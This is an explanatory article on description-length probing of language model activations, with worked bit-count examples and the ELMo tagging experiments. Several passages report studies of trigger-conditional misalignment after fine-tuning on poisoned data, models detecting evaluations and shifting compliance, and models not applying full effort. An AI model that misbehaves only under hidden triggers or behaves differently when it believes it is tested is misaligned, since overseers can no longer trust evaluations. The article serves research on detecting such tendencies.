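# Measuring hidden behavioral tendencies by how cheaply a model can encode them

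## Probes, behavioral tendencies and code length

Description-length probing measures how easily a small classifier can learn a property of a text from a language model's internal activations. Voita and Titov (2020) devised it in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* to find out how well language models represent grammatical categories such as noun and verb. The result is the length, in bits, of the message one person would have to send another to convey the correct labels for a set of texts, when both already have the model's activations for those texts. The message is short when the activations show the property clearly.

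Grammar was a natural starting point because linguists mostly agree on the labels. Researchers have since applied the same measurement, and similar ones, to properties related to a model's behavior, such as which cue it relies on or which of two tasks it would choose. A developer who could detect a tendency from a model's activations would not have to wait for the model to display it. It is far from clear whether a short code is enough to infer a tendency, and the answer depends on what the code length measures.

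### Activations and probes

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. It computes these probabilities through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a vector for every token, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and passes it to the next layer. Researchers call these vectors the model's activations, or its representation of the input. Nobody decides in advance what each number should represent.

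A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a label from a model's activations, with the model left unchanged. To test whether a layer carries information about the truth of statements, a researcher runs a few thousand true and false sentences through the model, stores the vector that the layer computes at the last token of each sentence, and trains the probe on these vectors. The simplest probe is linear. It multiplies each number in the vector by a weight, adds up the products and converts the sum into a probability of "true". Its accuracy is the share of sentences it classifies correctly among those not used in training. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes accuracy, which describes a whole dataset, from the probe's score, which is the weighted sum for one prompt. The score measures how strongly that prompt lines up with the concept.

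Voita and Titov point out that probes often do nearly as well on randomly initialized networks as on trained ones. They also note that accuracy can be just as high on control tasks, whose labels are random but consistent, so that a probe can only memorize them. A survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), adds that a probe may pick up something merely correlated with the property, as the frequency of a word correlates with its part of speech. Earlier researchers shrank the probe or its training set until the expected differences appeared, which works but requires choosing how far to shrink. Code length increases with the complexity of the probe or the amount of data it needs, so Voita and Titov argue that researchers don't have to search for the right setting.

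### Tendencies, preferences and goals

A behavioral tendency is a regularity in what a model does across a class of situations, whether or not ordinary testing shows it. In *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) call much the same thing a propensity and contrast it with capability. They argue that more capability never makes a system do worse at a task, but a tendency that is too strong or too weak can. In their example, a system with a bias toward red has to pick the pot with more money in it. If the red pot holds $100 and the blue one $101, even a slight bias produces the wrong choice. If the blue pot holds $200, the bias has to be much stronger to do so. A series of such offers can therefore measure the strength of the bias, provided the system can compare the sums perfectly.

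The same paper criticizes most existing tests of tendencies for reporting one average rate over a collection of prompts. That average changes with the mix of prompts. It also mixes up tendency with ability, since a model may fail to show a tendency on hard items because it cannot do them.

A preference is a tendency to choose one kind of outcome over another when both are on offer, so someone who repeatedly finds the system taking the red pot has found a preference. A goal is an outcome that a model's choices promote across varied situations and by varied means. If the system also repainted blue pots red and persuaded the person who stocks the table to stop buying blue ones, red pots would begin to look like a goal.

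Goals are still hard to define. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, examine a definition on which behavior is directed at a goal to the extent that the hypothesis of optimizing for that goal predicts the behavior well. This definition distinguishes a mouse that heads for the cheese at every turn of a maze from one that wanders at random. But if the maze has no cheese, every path serves the goal equally well, and the definition no longer distinguishes the two. It is also unclear how specifically to describe the goal, since the mouse's behavior may fit the goal of eating this piece of cheese, eating any cheese, or no longer being hungry. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, and they extend this concern to classifiers trained on activations, which face the same question of how specifically to describe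 a goal.

The objection about grain doesn't seem like enough reason to give up measuring. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) avoids part of the difficulty by comparing what a model does with what it can do. For example, it compares how many measurements a model takes when its only task is to estimate a block's height with how many it takes when the estimate is the first step of a larger task. The models of early 2025 mostly fell short of full effort, each to a fairly similar degree across tasks. The objection does matter when training a probe, which requires a label for every example, because an experimenter can label an example "chose the riskier of two options" much more easily than "has the goal of taking risks."

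### How tests of output miss a tendency

The usual way to look for a tendency is to prompt a model and count the answers that show it. This fails when the prompts leave out the situations in which the tendency appears. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on recipes, a fifth of which were for fish dishes and contained a poisonous ingredient. They then asked general questions unrelated to cooking. The model gave no harmful answers to the standard wording. When they changed the prompt "Hey I feel bored on a road trip" to be about a fishing trip, 8.7% of the answers were misaligned, as were 4.3% of the answers to a question about making a quick buck in the maritime industry.

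In a second experiment, they trained GPT-4o on a mixture of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversation. Its rate of misaligned answers on the standard questions stayed below 0.4% even when nine tenths of the mixture was insecure code. When the questions also told the model to format its answer as a Python string, which resembles the code in the training data, the rate was 22.3% with one fifth insecure code and 25.0% with nine tenths. A tester who did not ask for Python strings would have passed all these models.

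Models can also detect signs that they are being tested. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) asked 37 openly available models to sort transcripts into tests and real use. Of these, 24 did better than chance, though the best still did worse than people. The researchers also gave 35 models harmful requests with different framings. Mean compliance was 18.0% for the plain request, 12.2% with an added line saying the situation was real, and 13.2% with a line saying a grader would assess the response. Since both lines lowered compliance, the results don't fit a simple account in which models behave well under test and badly otherwise. They do show that adding a sentence that doesn't change the content of a request can shift the measured rate by about a third.

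Evidence is mixed on how much a model's awareness of being tested affects its behavior. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reviews work in which artificially raising or lowering this awareness changed behavior, but the size and direction of the change varied between models. It also cites a study in which inserting or deleting explicit remarks about being tested had at most small effects on the answers of open reasoning models.

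Activations did hold up better than answers in one respect. Nayan and colleagues rewrote prompts until the models' own classifications of test and real use fell below chance, but probes on the activations still distinguished the two almost perfectly. As the researchers acknowledge, however, earlier work had found that probes trained to separate benchmark prompts from chat mostly track the format of the prompt. A probe that still works after the model's behavior changes may therefore be detecting format rather than whether the prompt is a test.

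### Log loss as a number of bits

Information theory links prediction to message length through a thought experiment in which a sender has a set of inputs and their labels, and a receiver has only the inputs. For a probe, the inputs are activation vectors, and the labels might be "true" and "false". The sender wants to transmit the labels exactly, in as few bits as possible. If the two have agreed on a classifier beforehand, both can run it on the shared inputs and get the same probabilities for every label. The sender can then give short codewords to the labels to which the classifier assigns high probability, and long ones to the rest.

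Codewords can't all be short, because the receiver has to be able to tell where each one ends, so no codeword may be the beginning of another. A one-bit codeword therefore uses up half of the space of possible bit strings, a two-bit codeword uses up a quarter, and so on, and these shares cannot add up to more than one. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) recall this result, Kraft's inequality, in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, along with its consequence that any probability distribution determines a code. A label with probability p gets a share p of the space, and hence a codeword of −log₂ p bits. Real codewords have whole numbers of bits, but rounding adds at most one bit to a code for the entire sequence of labels.

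The correct label therefore takes 1 bit to send if the classifier gives it probability 1/2, about 0.015 bits at probability 0.99, and 6.6 bits at probability 0.01. This quantity is the same log loss, or cross-entropy, that engineers minimize when they train classifiers. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) computes it with natural logarithms, as training software usually does, and divides by ln 2 to get bits.

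Accuracy leaves out much of this information. A probe that gives probability 0.6 to the right answer every time has an accuracy of 100%, the same as one that gives 0.99 every time, but its labels take 0.74 bits each to encode, about fifty times as many. An overconfident probe that makes a few bad errors can also have respectable accuracy but a very large code length.

### The uniform, variational and online codes

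The plainest code involves no learning. With n labels and K possible values for each, and all values treated as equally likely, the cost is

L(uniform) = n log₂ K.

The uniform code is the baseline for all the other results. Compression is the uniform code length divided by the measured one, so higher compression means an easier label. Voita and Titov took most of their method from *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (Blier and Ollivier, 2018), which also proves that no code can do appreciably better than the uniform code on labels from fair coin flips. For 1,000 flips, the chance that a given code needs fewer than 989 bits is below one in a thousand. A large network can memorize random labels and reach perfect accuracy on its training set, but the labels are then stored in its weights, which the receiver does not have.

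A trained probe is generally difficult to use as a code because the receiver needs the probe too, and it was trained on labels the receiver doesn't yet have. The sender could transmit the probe's weights first and then the labels, which makes a two-part code. Done naively, this takes far too many bits. A network with a million weights at 32 bits each takes 32 million bits, which Blier and Ollivier note is about 200 times what a uniform code needs for the labels in CIFAR-10, a standard dataset with 50,000 training images.

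The variational code makes the weights cheaper by sending them imprecisely. Sender and receiver agree in advance on a distribution α over possible weights. Training produces a second distribution, β, which is narrow for weights whose exact value matters and wide for those where almost any value would do. The cost is

L(variational) = KL(β ‖ α) − E[ Σᵢ log₂ p(yᵢ | xᵢ, θ) ], with weights θ drawn from β.

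The first term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average under β of log₂ β(θ) − log₂ α(θ). It measures the bits needed to encode the probe. If the probe has learned nothing from training, β equals α and the term is zero. The second term is the expected log loss, which measures the bits needed to encode the labels yᵢ given the activations xᵢ. A complicated probe may lower the second term, but it also raises the first.

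The online code, also called the prequential code, never sends any weights. Beforehand the two parties agree on the form of the probe, the training procedure, the random seed and a series of boundaries t₁ < t₂ < … that cut the n labels into blocks. The sender transmits the first block, labels 1 to t₁, with the uniform code, since there is nothing yet to learn from. Now both parties hold the same t₁ labeled examples. Each trains a probe on them, and because everything about the training is fixed in advance, they end up with identical probes. The sender uses that probe to encode the second block. The receiver decodes it, both retrain on all the labels sent so far, and the new probe encodes the third block. They go on like this to the end. The total is

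L(online) = t₁ log₂ K − Σₛ log₂ p(yₛ₊₁ | xₛ₊₁, θₛ),

where yₛ₊₁ and xₛ₊₁ are the labels and activations in block s + 1, and θₛ are the weights of the probe trained on blocks 1 to s. It is essential that a probe never trains on a block before encoding it. Memorization therefore earns nothing, except insofar as what the probe has memorized turns up again later.

Blocks may have any size. Voita and Titov put the boundaries at 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8 percent of the data and so on, roughly doubling each time, so the probe makes its early predictions after training on very few examples, and the last block holds half of the dataset. Sun, Atanasova and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models*, used blocks of one label each, and their labels describe behavior. They gave language models passages that contradict what the models had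 learned, for instance that a Welsh football club has its headquarters in Ankara, and recorded whether the answer came from the passage or from memory. The inputs to their classifier were importance scores for words in the passage, not activations. They compute code length the same way and report it in bits per label.

The variational and online codes can give different lengths. A uniform code takes 199,000 bits to encode the labels of MNIST's 60,000 handwritten training digits. Blier and Ollivier reduced this to 22,200 bits with a variational code and 4,100 with an online code. Voita and Titov found that the two codes gave similar results for probes, and they suspect that the particular variational technique Blier and Ollivier used caused the earlier gap. Most people will choose the online code because it only requires training an ordinary probe several times.

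One known weakness of prequential coding is that a large classifier trained on very few examples may be confidently wrong, so the early blocks of labels take more bits to encode than they would with uniform guessing. In one of Blier and Ollivier's runs on CIFAR-10, the number of bits per label fell below the uniform level after 1,000 images, but the total code length took 5,000 images to do so. Switching between several versions of the classifier during encoding removes most of the excess.

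### An example with 1,000 labels

Suppose there are 1,000 sentences, half labeled yes and half no. The uniform code needs 1,000 bits to send the labels. The sender splits the labels into blocks of 100, 100, 200 and 600. Probes A and B read the activations of two different layers of a model.

| Block | Labels | Probe A, bits per label | Probe A, bits | Probe B, bits per label | Probe B, bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
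| 1 | 100 | 1 | 100 | 1 | 100 |
| 2 | 100 | 0.8 | 80 | 1 | 100 |
| 3 | 200 | 0.5 | 100 | 0.9 | 180 |
| 4 | 600 | 0.3 | 180 | 0.3 | 180 |
| Total | 1,000 | | 460 | | 560 |

Probe A gives a compression of 1,000 / 460, or 2.17, and probe B gives 1,000 / 560, or 1.79. By the last block they predict equally well. A well-calibrated probe that uses 0.3 bits per label and assigns the same confidence to every answer is right about 95% of the time, so an experimenter who looked only at final accuracy would report 95% for both layers and see no difference. But probe B needed more examples to reach that accuracy. After 100 examples, probe A already predicted better than chance, while probe B did not, and was only slightly better than chance after 200.

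Subtraction separates the bits needed to encode the labels from the bits needed to learn the probe. If either probe, once trained on all 1,000 labels, would still need 0.3 bits per label, a receiver who had the finished probe from the start would need 300 bits. Probe A's online code took 460 bits, so learning accounted for 160 of them. For probe B, learning accounted for 260 bits. Probe A's 160 bits consist of 70 from the first block, 50 from the second and 40 from the third. Each block's contribution is its excess over 0.3 bits per label, multiplied by its number of labels. On a graph of loss against number of examples, the total is the area between the curve and its final level. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same area as a quick estimate of how much structure a network has learned from its data.

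An online code encodes only the labels, not the network's weights. Blier and Ollivier, and later Voita and Titov, still interpreted the difference as the model's description length. They reasoned intuitively that the receiver ends up with the trained network, so the code must include a description of it. In October 2026, Yang and colleagues proved that the expected difference is an upper bound on the description length of the trained weights, when the weights are encoded using the distribution over weights that the training procedure produces. The theorem applies when the trained network fits its training labels almost perfectly. Both probes in the example still have a loss of 0.3 bits per label, which is too high for the theorem to apply, so for them the difference is a sensible estimate rather than a bound.

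Compression also depends on the size of the dataset. With 9,000 more labels at 0.3 bits each, the totals become 3,160 and 3,260 bits. Compression rises to 3.16 for probe A and 3.07 for probe B, so the two layers look nearly alike, although neither has changed. With only the first 200 labels, compression would have been 1.11 for probe A and exactly 1 for probe B. Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020) raise this objection in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*. They argue that a description length measures a property of an evaluation dataset of a given size. They propose fixing a target loss and counting only the bits above it, which they call surplus description length. With a target of 0.3 bits per label, the surplus is 160 bits for probe A and 260 for probe B, and it stays the same however many labels are added at 0.3 bits each. Anyone who prefers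 plain compression should at least keep the number of labels and the block boundaries the same across comparisons.

### Reading cost and fine-tuning cost

The methods so far keep the language model fixed and train only a probe on its activations. The number of bits needed to transmit the labels then measures how hard the labels are to read from those activations.

Another kind of measurement changes the model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on new examples. It measures how much data, how many bits or how large a change in weights it takes to make the model show a behavior. Donoway and colleagues apply the online protocol directly to fine-tuning. The sender and receiver start with identical copies of the whole language model. The sender encodes each desired answer with the model's current probabilities, and both copies then take the same training step. The receiver can therefore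 rebuild the final weights from the answers alone, whereas sending the weights themselves might require billions of bits. The excess description length is the total number of bits used to encode the answers minus the number the finished model would need to encode as many new answers.

The two code lengths, one for a probe and one for fine-tuning, are easy to confuse because their formulas look almost identical, but either can be short when the other is long. A model that has seen a little Welsh may represent the difference between Welsh and English so clearly that a probe learns it from a few sentences, yet need a great deal of fine-tuning before it writes decent Welsh. Conversely, a model that never answers in capital letters will probably start to do so after a handful of examples, though its activations on ordinary prompts may contain nothing for a probe to detect. A short code length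 for the probe shows that a distinction is available in the model's present activations, while a short code length for fine-tuning shows that the model needs little training to act in a certain way.

When several rules fit the training labels, the amount of data influences which one a learner adopts. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as a search for the shortest two-part code, in which a rule takes a fixed number of bits to describe plus some extra bits for every label. For example, a network learning to tell water birds from land birds can use the background of the photograph, which is simple but sometimes misleading, or the shape of the bird. Suppose the background rule takes 50 bits to describe and 0.4 extra bits per photograph, and the shape rule takes 250 bits and 0.1. The background rule then gives the shorter code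 below 667 photographs, and the shape rule gives it above that number. In experiments with colored digits, they found that networks switched from one feature to another much as this kind of calculation predicts. A probe or fine-tuned model may therefore rely on a different cue merely because the experimenter collected more data.

### What a short code implies

Information theory puts a ceiling on compression. Let H(y) be the entropy of the labels, the average number of bits per label for someone who knows how common each label is but cannot see the activations. Let H(y | x) be the entropy that remains once the activations are known. On average no code can use fewer than H(y | x) bits per label, so for a code with average length L per label

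H(y) − L ≤ H(y) − H(y | x) = I(y; x).

The right-hand side is the mutual information between labels and activations. In the example, H(y) is 1 bit. Probe A averages 0.46 bits per label, which suggests that its layer carries at least 0.54 bits about the label. The finished probe, at 0.3 bits per label, raises this lower bound to 0.7 bits. If the best possible prediction from the activations still left 0.2 bits of uncertainty per label, no probe could achieve a compression above 5.

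Because behavior is often lopsided, it is fairer to compare code length with H(y) than with uniform guessing. If a model does something in 5% of cases, H(y) is only 0.29 bits. Encoding every label with the probabilities 0.05 and 0.95, without using the activations, gives a compression of about 3.5 over uniform guessing. A compression of 3.5 for a rare tendency may therefore not be evidence that the activations contain any information about it.

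The inequality also runs in only one direction, so although a short code proves that the information is there, a long code may only mean that the probe failed to find it. Finzi and colleagues give the extreme case of a pseudorandom generator, a program that expands a short secret seed into a long string of bits. Anyone with the seed can reproduce the string exactly, but an observer with limited computing power and no seed cannot distinguish it from coin flips. Mutual information does not capture this difference because it assumes an observer with unlimited computing power.

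For the same reason, mutual information is a poor measure of what a language model has done with its input. A model computes its activations from the text by a fixed procedure, so they cannot contain more information about a label than the text does. The layers can, however, rearrange that information so that a small probe finds it quickly, and code length reflects this. A short code therefore supports the claim that the label is easy to learn from the activations, which is stronger than the claim that the information is present in them.

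A probe's code length still describes only the probe and the activations, and the rest of the model may not use the property at all. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, counts this among the main limitations of probing. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) recommends using probes only to generate hypotheses, which experiments that intervene on the activations should then confirm. Code length is a better measure than accuracy of how readable a property is, but it doesn't measure whether the model uses that property.

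Recent experiments show that a probe can rely on features that have little effect on the model's next token. Palit and colleagues traced which internal features of Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, contribute to a probe for toxic text and which contribute to the model's choice of next token. Deleting the features that contribute only to the probe cut its average score from 102.5 to 41.3 and did not change the top next token on any prompt. Deleting the features that contribute only to the output changed that token on every prompt but did not change the probe's score. The separation was less clean for a probe that detects true statements, where deleting the probe-only features changed the top token on a quarter of the prompts. One next token is a narrow measure of behavior, and a model might use its recognition of toxicity later in a reply.

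Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, ran a similar comparison on a larger Gemma model instructed to answer factual questions wrongly. They ranked the model's internal features by how closely each lined up with a truth probe, and again by how strongly each affected the choice between "True" and "False". Only 12 features appeared in the top 100 of both rankings. Removing features that ranked high on both lists flipped between 13% and 27% of the answers, while removing an equal number that ranked high only on the probe list flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. When the features were ranked on one half of the statements and tested on the other, the gap between the first two groups shrank to 12.2% against 8.5%. Alignment with a probe is thus much better than random selection at finding the features that drive an answer, but it is unreliable on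 its own.

To get evidence that a model uses a property, an experimenter has to intervene, for example by erasing the property from the model's activations and checking whether its output changes. *Preliminary Insights in Chronos Frequency Data Understanding and Reconstruction* (2026), which studies a time series forecasting model, combines the online code with LEACE, a technique that transforms the activations so that no linear probe can recover the property. If the output stays the same, the model was not using the property, or at least not the part that a linear probe could read.

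Such tests have produced mixed results. Belinkov describes experiments in which researchers removed parts of speech and other grammatical properties from a model's activations and concluded that probes do not always identify what the model uses. He also reports a 2021 study in which a property's description length correlated with whether the model's predictions were consistent with that property.

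## Part-of-speech tags and random tags in ELMo

Description-length probing grew out of a dispute in 2019 and 2020 over what a probe's accuracy shows. The main experiments used ELMo, a 2018 language model that transformer models soon replaced. ELMo has three layers. Layer 0 computes a vector for each word from its spelling alone, so a word has the same vector in every sentence. Layers 1 and 2 are recurrent networks that process the sentence in both directions, so their vectors for a word also depend on the words around it.

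The probes had to predict parts of speech in the Penn Treebank, a collection of English sentences that linguists tagged by hand. It has 45 tags, and many words can take more than one. For example, "run" is a noun in "a long run" and a verb in "they run". Few people doubted that a trained language model represents such distinctions, so the task is a good test of the measuring method. If the method gave odd results for nouns and verbs, there would be little reason to trust it when the label is a preference.

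### One random tag for each word

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, asked whether a successful probe reads the tag from ELMo's activations or has learned to tag words itself. Given enough examples, a flexible probe can learn which tag usually goes with each word, and it then needs only the word's identity from the activations.

To find out how well a probe can memorize a tag for each word, they built a control task that tests only that. For each distinct word in the vocabulary, they drew one of the 45 tags at random and gave it to every occurrence of the word, whatever the sentence. If "run" draws the adverb tag, it is an adverb throughout the training and test data. They drew the tags in proportion to their real frequencies, so common tags stay common. Since the tag of "run" doesn't help predict the tag of "runs" or "walk", the probe has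 to memorize each word separately, and it can only guess at words missing from its training data.

Each word needs to keep the same random tag every time it occurs. If every occurrence had a fresh random tag, no probe could predict the tags in new sentences, and probe accuracy on any real task would look impressive by comparison.

Selectivity is a probe's accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones. A linear probe on layer 1 got 97.2% of the real tags right and 71.2% of the random ones, for a selectivity of 26.0. A network with one hidden layer of 1,000 units got 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. The hidden layer added 0.1 points on the real tags and 21.6 on the random ones, so the larger probe's small advantage may come from its capacity to memorize. On the harder task of finding which word each word depends on grammatically, the same kind of network did slightly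 better on the control labels than on the real ones.

Hewitt and Liang then tried to make the network more selective. Dropout, which switches off random units during training and was the most popular remedy at the time, left selectivity at 4.1. Shrinking the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised it to 16.6 and lowered accuracy on the real tags by only a tenth of a point. Training on fewer sentences also raised selectivity for tags, but in the dependency task it badly hurt accuracy on the real labels. A researcher would therefore have to search for good settings for each new property.

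The two probes also made different mistakes. The linear probe more often mistook adjectives for nouns. The network probe tended to tag "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural proper noun, though the treebank tags it as singular. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the probe detected a proper name and a plural ending separately and combined them. A probe for a behavioral tendency could likewise produce its label by combining features that the model itself never combines.

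### Accuracy and selectivity rank the layers differently

Earlier studies had found that probes tag words better from ELMo's layer 1 than from layer 2. Hewitt and Liang compared both with an untrained recurrent network that received ELMo's word vectors as input. These are the results for the linear probe, in percent:

| Activations | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |
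| Layer 1 | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Layer 2 | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |

Layer 2 has by far the highest selectivity, although layer 1 has the highest accuracy. Layer 2 is barely more accurate than a network that has learned nothing about context. Hewitt and Liang suggest that a probe can identify the word more easily in layer 1, which is closer to the word vectors, and use it as a clue to the tag. Layer 2 has lost more of the word's identity, so a probe that still reaches 96.6% accuracy there must be relying on something else.

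This is plausible, but selectivity cannot establish it. Layer 2's selectivity is higher only because its accuracy on the random tags is lower. That could mean the layer represents parts of speech better, or only that it represents individual words worse.

### Code lengths for real and random tags

Voita and Titov used the same data, with 950,028 tagged words for training, and chose one of the least selective probes, a network with two hidden layers of 1,000 units each. Each cell of the table gives the result for the real tags, then for the random tags:

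| Layer | Accuracy, % | Online code, kilobits | Variational code, kilobits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7 / 96.3 | 173 / 302 | 163 / 267 |
| 1 | 97.5 / 91.9 | 96 / 515 | 85 / 470 |
| 2 | 97.3 / 89.4 | 115 / 717 | 103 / 612 |

Encoding the tags with uniform guesses would take a little over 5 million bits, so the online code compresses the real tags by a factor of about 53 at layer 1 and the random tags by a factor of about 10.

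The most striking case is layer 0, where the code for the random tags is almost twice as long as the code for the real ones, even though the probe is more accurate on the random tags. Someone who looked only at accuracy would conclude that ELMo's word vectors represent an arbitrary list of tags better than they represent parts of speech.

Both results make sense given how layer 0 works. It gives a word the same vector in every sentence, and the word's random tag is also fixed, so a probe that has memorized the vocabulary makes no mistakes on familiar words. The real tag of "run" depends on the sentence, which layer 0 doesn't encode, so even a perfect probe will sometimes be wrong. But real tags follow patterns. Most words ending in "-ly" are adverbs, so a probe trained on a few dozen of them can often predict the tag of a new one. Random tags have no such patterns, so the probe has to learn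 each word's tag separately, and the online code length includes the extra bits from all the bad predictions it makes while learning.

The random tags take more bits to encode at each higher layer, which fits Hewitt and Liang's view that word identity becomes harder to read. The code for the real tags is shortest at layer 1, so code length favors layer 1, as accuracy does, while selectivity favors layer 2. The original worry remains, because if a probe learns faster from layer 1 because the words are easier to identify there, that also shortens the code. The random code is 5.4 times as long as the real one at layer 1 and 6.2 times as long at layer 2, so a comparison with the control again favors layer 2. With code length, there is no need to tune the probe until it fails the control task, but the control still provides information that the code for the real tags doesn't.

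The variational code also shows how large a probe each task requires, because Voita and Titov's training method removes units that take more bits to describe than they save in encoding the tags. At ELMo's layer 1, the probe for real tags kept 55 and 35 units in its two hidden layers, out of 1,000 each, while the probe for random tags kept 272 and 260.

### Ten probes, five seeds and an untrained ELMo

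Voita and Titov repeated the experiment with ten probes, each with one or two hidden layers of 50 to 1,000 units. At layer 0, eight of the probes were more accurate on the random tags, and only the two smallest were more accurate on the real ones. The online code was shorter for the real tags with all ten probes, and ranking the layers by code length always put layer 1 first, layer 2 second and layer 0 last.

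At layer 0, the real tags also had nearly the same code length with every probe, between 163 and 173 kilobits. The code length for the random tags ranged from 275 to 438 kilobits and was longest for the smallest probes, which have little capacity to memorize labels. Code length therefore still depends on the probe when the labels have no simple pattern, so the ratio of control to real code length is comparable only between studies that use the same probe.

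Changing the random seed, which determines a probe's initial weights, had a similar effect. With one seed, the probe's accuracy was 97.48% on layer 1 and 97.31% on layer 2. With another, it was 97.38% on layer 1 and 97.48% on layer 2, so layer 2 scored higher. The code lengths of the two layers differed clearly across five seeds.

In a second experiment, with a larger corpus and seven tasks, Voita and Titov compared ELMo with a version that kept its trained word vectors but had random weights everywhere above them. For parts of speech, probes on layer 1 scored 97.8% with the trained model and 95.7% with the random one. The online code was 192 kilobits long for the trained model and 294 for the random one, so code length separates the two much more clearly than accuracy does.

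Compared with layer 0's code of 462 kilobits, trained recurrent layers saved 270 kilobits and random ones saved 168. Random layers still mix the vectors of neighboring words, and a probe can learn to use the neighbors. A short code may therefore partly reflect the architecture rather than training. For coreference, however, the task of deciding whether two phrases refer to the same thing, the random layers' online code was longer than layer 0's.

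### How the ranking depends on the amount of data

Even when layers are compared by code length, the result depends on the number of labels. Whitney and colleagues repeated the tagging experiment with datasets of different sizes. With 461 labels, the code for layer 0 was 12% shorter than the code for layer 1, but with 474,838 labels, the code for layer 1 was 43% shorter.

A simple example shows why this happens. Suppose that labels cost 0.5 bits each with representation A, however many the probe has seen. With representation B they cost 1 bit each for the first 400 labels and 0.1 bits after that. For n labels, where n is at least 400,

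L(A) = 0.5n

L(B) = 400 + 0.1(n − 400) = 360 + 0.1n.

A and B take the same number of bits when 0.4n = 360, so at n = 900 labels each takes 450 bits. At 500 labels, A takes 250 bits and B takes 410, so A looks much better. At 5,000 labels, A takes 2,500 bits and B takes only 860.

Whitney and colleagues construct such a case with two representations. The first is the correct answer with occasional random errors, so a learner predicts well from it immediately but never improves. The second is the raw data, from which a learner can work out the exact rule given enough examples. Layer 0 of ELMo partly resembles the first, because a word's usual tag is a good guess, but more data cannot remove the remaining errors.

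As a formula, their surplus description length for a target loss ε is

SDL(ε) = Σᵢ max(0, Lᵢ − ε),

where Lᵢ is the expected loss on a new label after training on i labels. With a target of 0.1 bits, B's surplus is 400 × 0.9 = 360 bits, and A's is infinite because A stays 0.4 bits above the target forever. They also propose sample complexity, the number of labels a probe needs in order to reach the target. That number is 400 for B, while A never gets there.

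The target in the tagging experiment was about 0.14 bits per label. A probe on layer 1 reached it after 237,967 labels and a probe on layer 2 after 474,838, while a probe on layer 0 did not reach it even with the full dataset. With only 461 labels, the loss for layer 1 was still about nine times its final value, and both measures gave only lower bounds. A researcher could tell from those bounds that it was too early to compare the layers, but could not tell this from plain code length.

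The choice of target loss can also reverse the ranking, just as the number of labels can. If the target in the example is 0.5 bits, A has no surplus and B has a surplus of 200 bits. But a target is easier to defend than an arbitrary dataset size, because it can be based on what someone needs the probe for. The dependence on dataset size is likely to be a serious problem for hidden tendencies, where labeled examples may be scarce. Someone with 300 examples of a rare behavior could easily pick the wrong layer, or conclude that a model lacks a tendency that another thousand examples would have revealed.

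Dataset size also affects the comparison with random tags. Once a probe at layer 0 has memorized the vocabulary, it needs almost no extra bits to encode further random tags, whereas ambiguous words keep adding to the code length of the real ones. If the corpus kept growing but added few new words, the random tags would eventually have the shorter code. The method therefore gives the correct result at layer 0 for a corpus of about a million words, but would not do so at every corpus size.

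### Probing as a measure of inductive bias

Immer, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2021), in *Probing as Quantifying Inductive Bias*, argue that researchers should stop asking how much linguistic structure a representation contains. They would ask how much it helps a learner with the task. A learner's inductive bias is what makes it favor some patterns over others before the data settle the matter, and a good representation gives a probe a bias toward the correct labels. They measure this with the Bayesian evidence, which is the probability of all the labels averaged over the probe's possible weights:

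p(y | x) = ∫ p(y | x, θ) p(θ) dθ,

where p(θ) is the distribution over weights before training. A probe that is too simple gives the labels a low probability because it cannot produce the pattern. A probe that is too flexible also gives them a low probability, because it spreads its bets over many other ways of labeling the data.

By the chain rule of probability, the evidence equals the probability of the first label, times the probability of the second given the first, and so on. Its negative logarithm is therefore the length of an online code with one label per block, in which the probe averages over all weights that fit the labels so far. Immer and colleagues note this equivalence. In practice, they differ from Voita and Titov by selecting the probe that best suits each representation, from linear probes and networks with one or two hidden layers.

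The experiments covered 28 tasks. The best probe for tasks on single words and pairs of words usually had a hidden layer, so allowing only linear probes would have put some representations at a disadvantage. Linear probes could also overfit, which means they prevent memorization less well than people often assume. On German words, a linear probe on BERT, an early transformer, did markedly worse on test data when the penalty on large weights was too small.

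With the right probe for each, fastText beat multilingual BERT at predicting verb tense, and at every single-word task in Turkish. FastText gives each word one fixed vector built from pieces of its spelling, and the researchers think this suits Turkish because Turkish words are long chains of suffixes. Similarly, when studying tendencies, a simple feature of the input may give a shorter code for the labels than a sophisticated model's activations do. A short code from the activations is more informative if encoding the same labels from the prompt's words alone takes a much longer code.

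Immer and colleagues also report that random representations never beat trained ones. This test is fairly easy to pass because their random vectors are fresh noise for every word and contain no information for a probe to find. An untrained network is a harder comparison because its outputs still depend on which words it was given.

### Why untrained networks score well

Ray Choudhury and Kalra (2023), in *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets*, attribute much of the original puzzle to the test data. By their count, a lookup table of words and tags from the training set would answer 97% of the test items in the Penn Treebank. They removed those items and retested probes with one hidden layer. Accuracy fell from about 97% to 84% with a trained BERT, and from about 83% to 49% with an untrained one. An ordinary probe was thus enough to show that accuracy with the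 untrained network had depended far more on memorized words.

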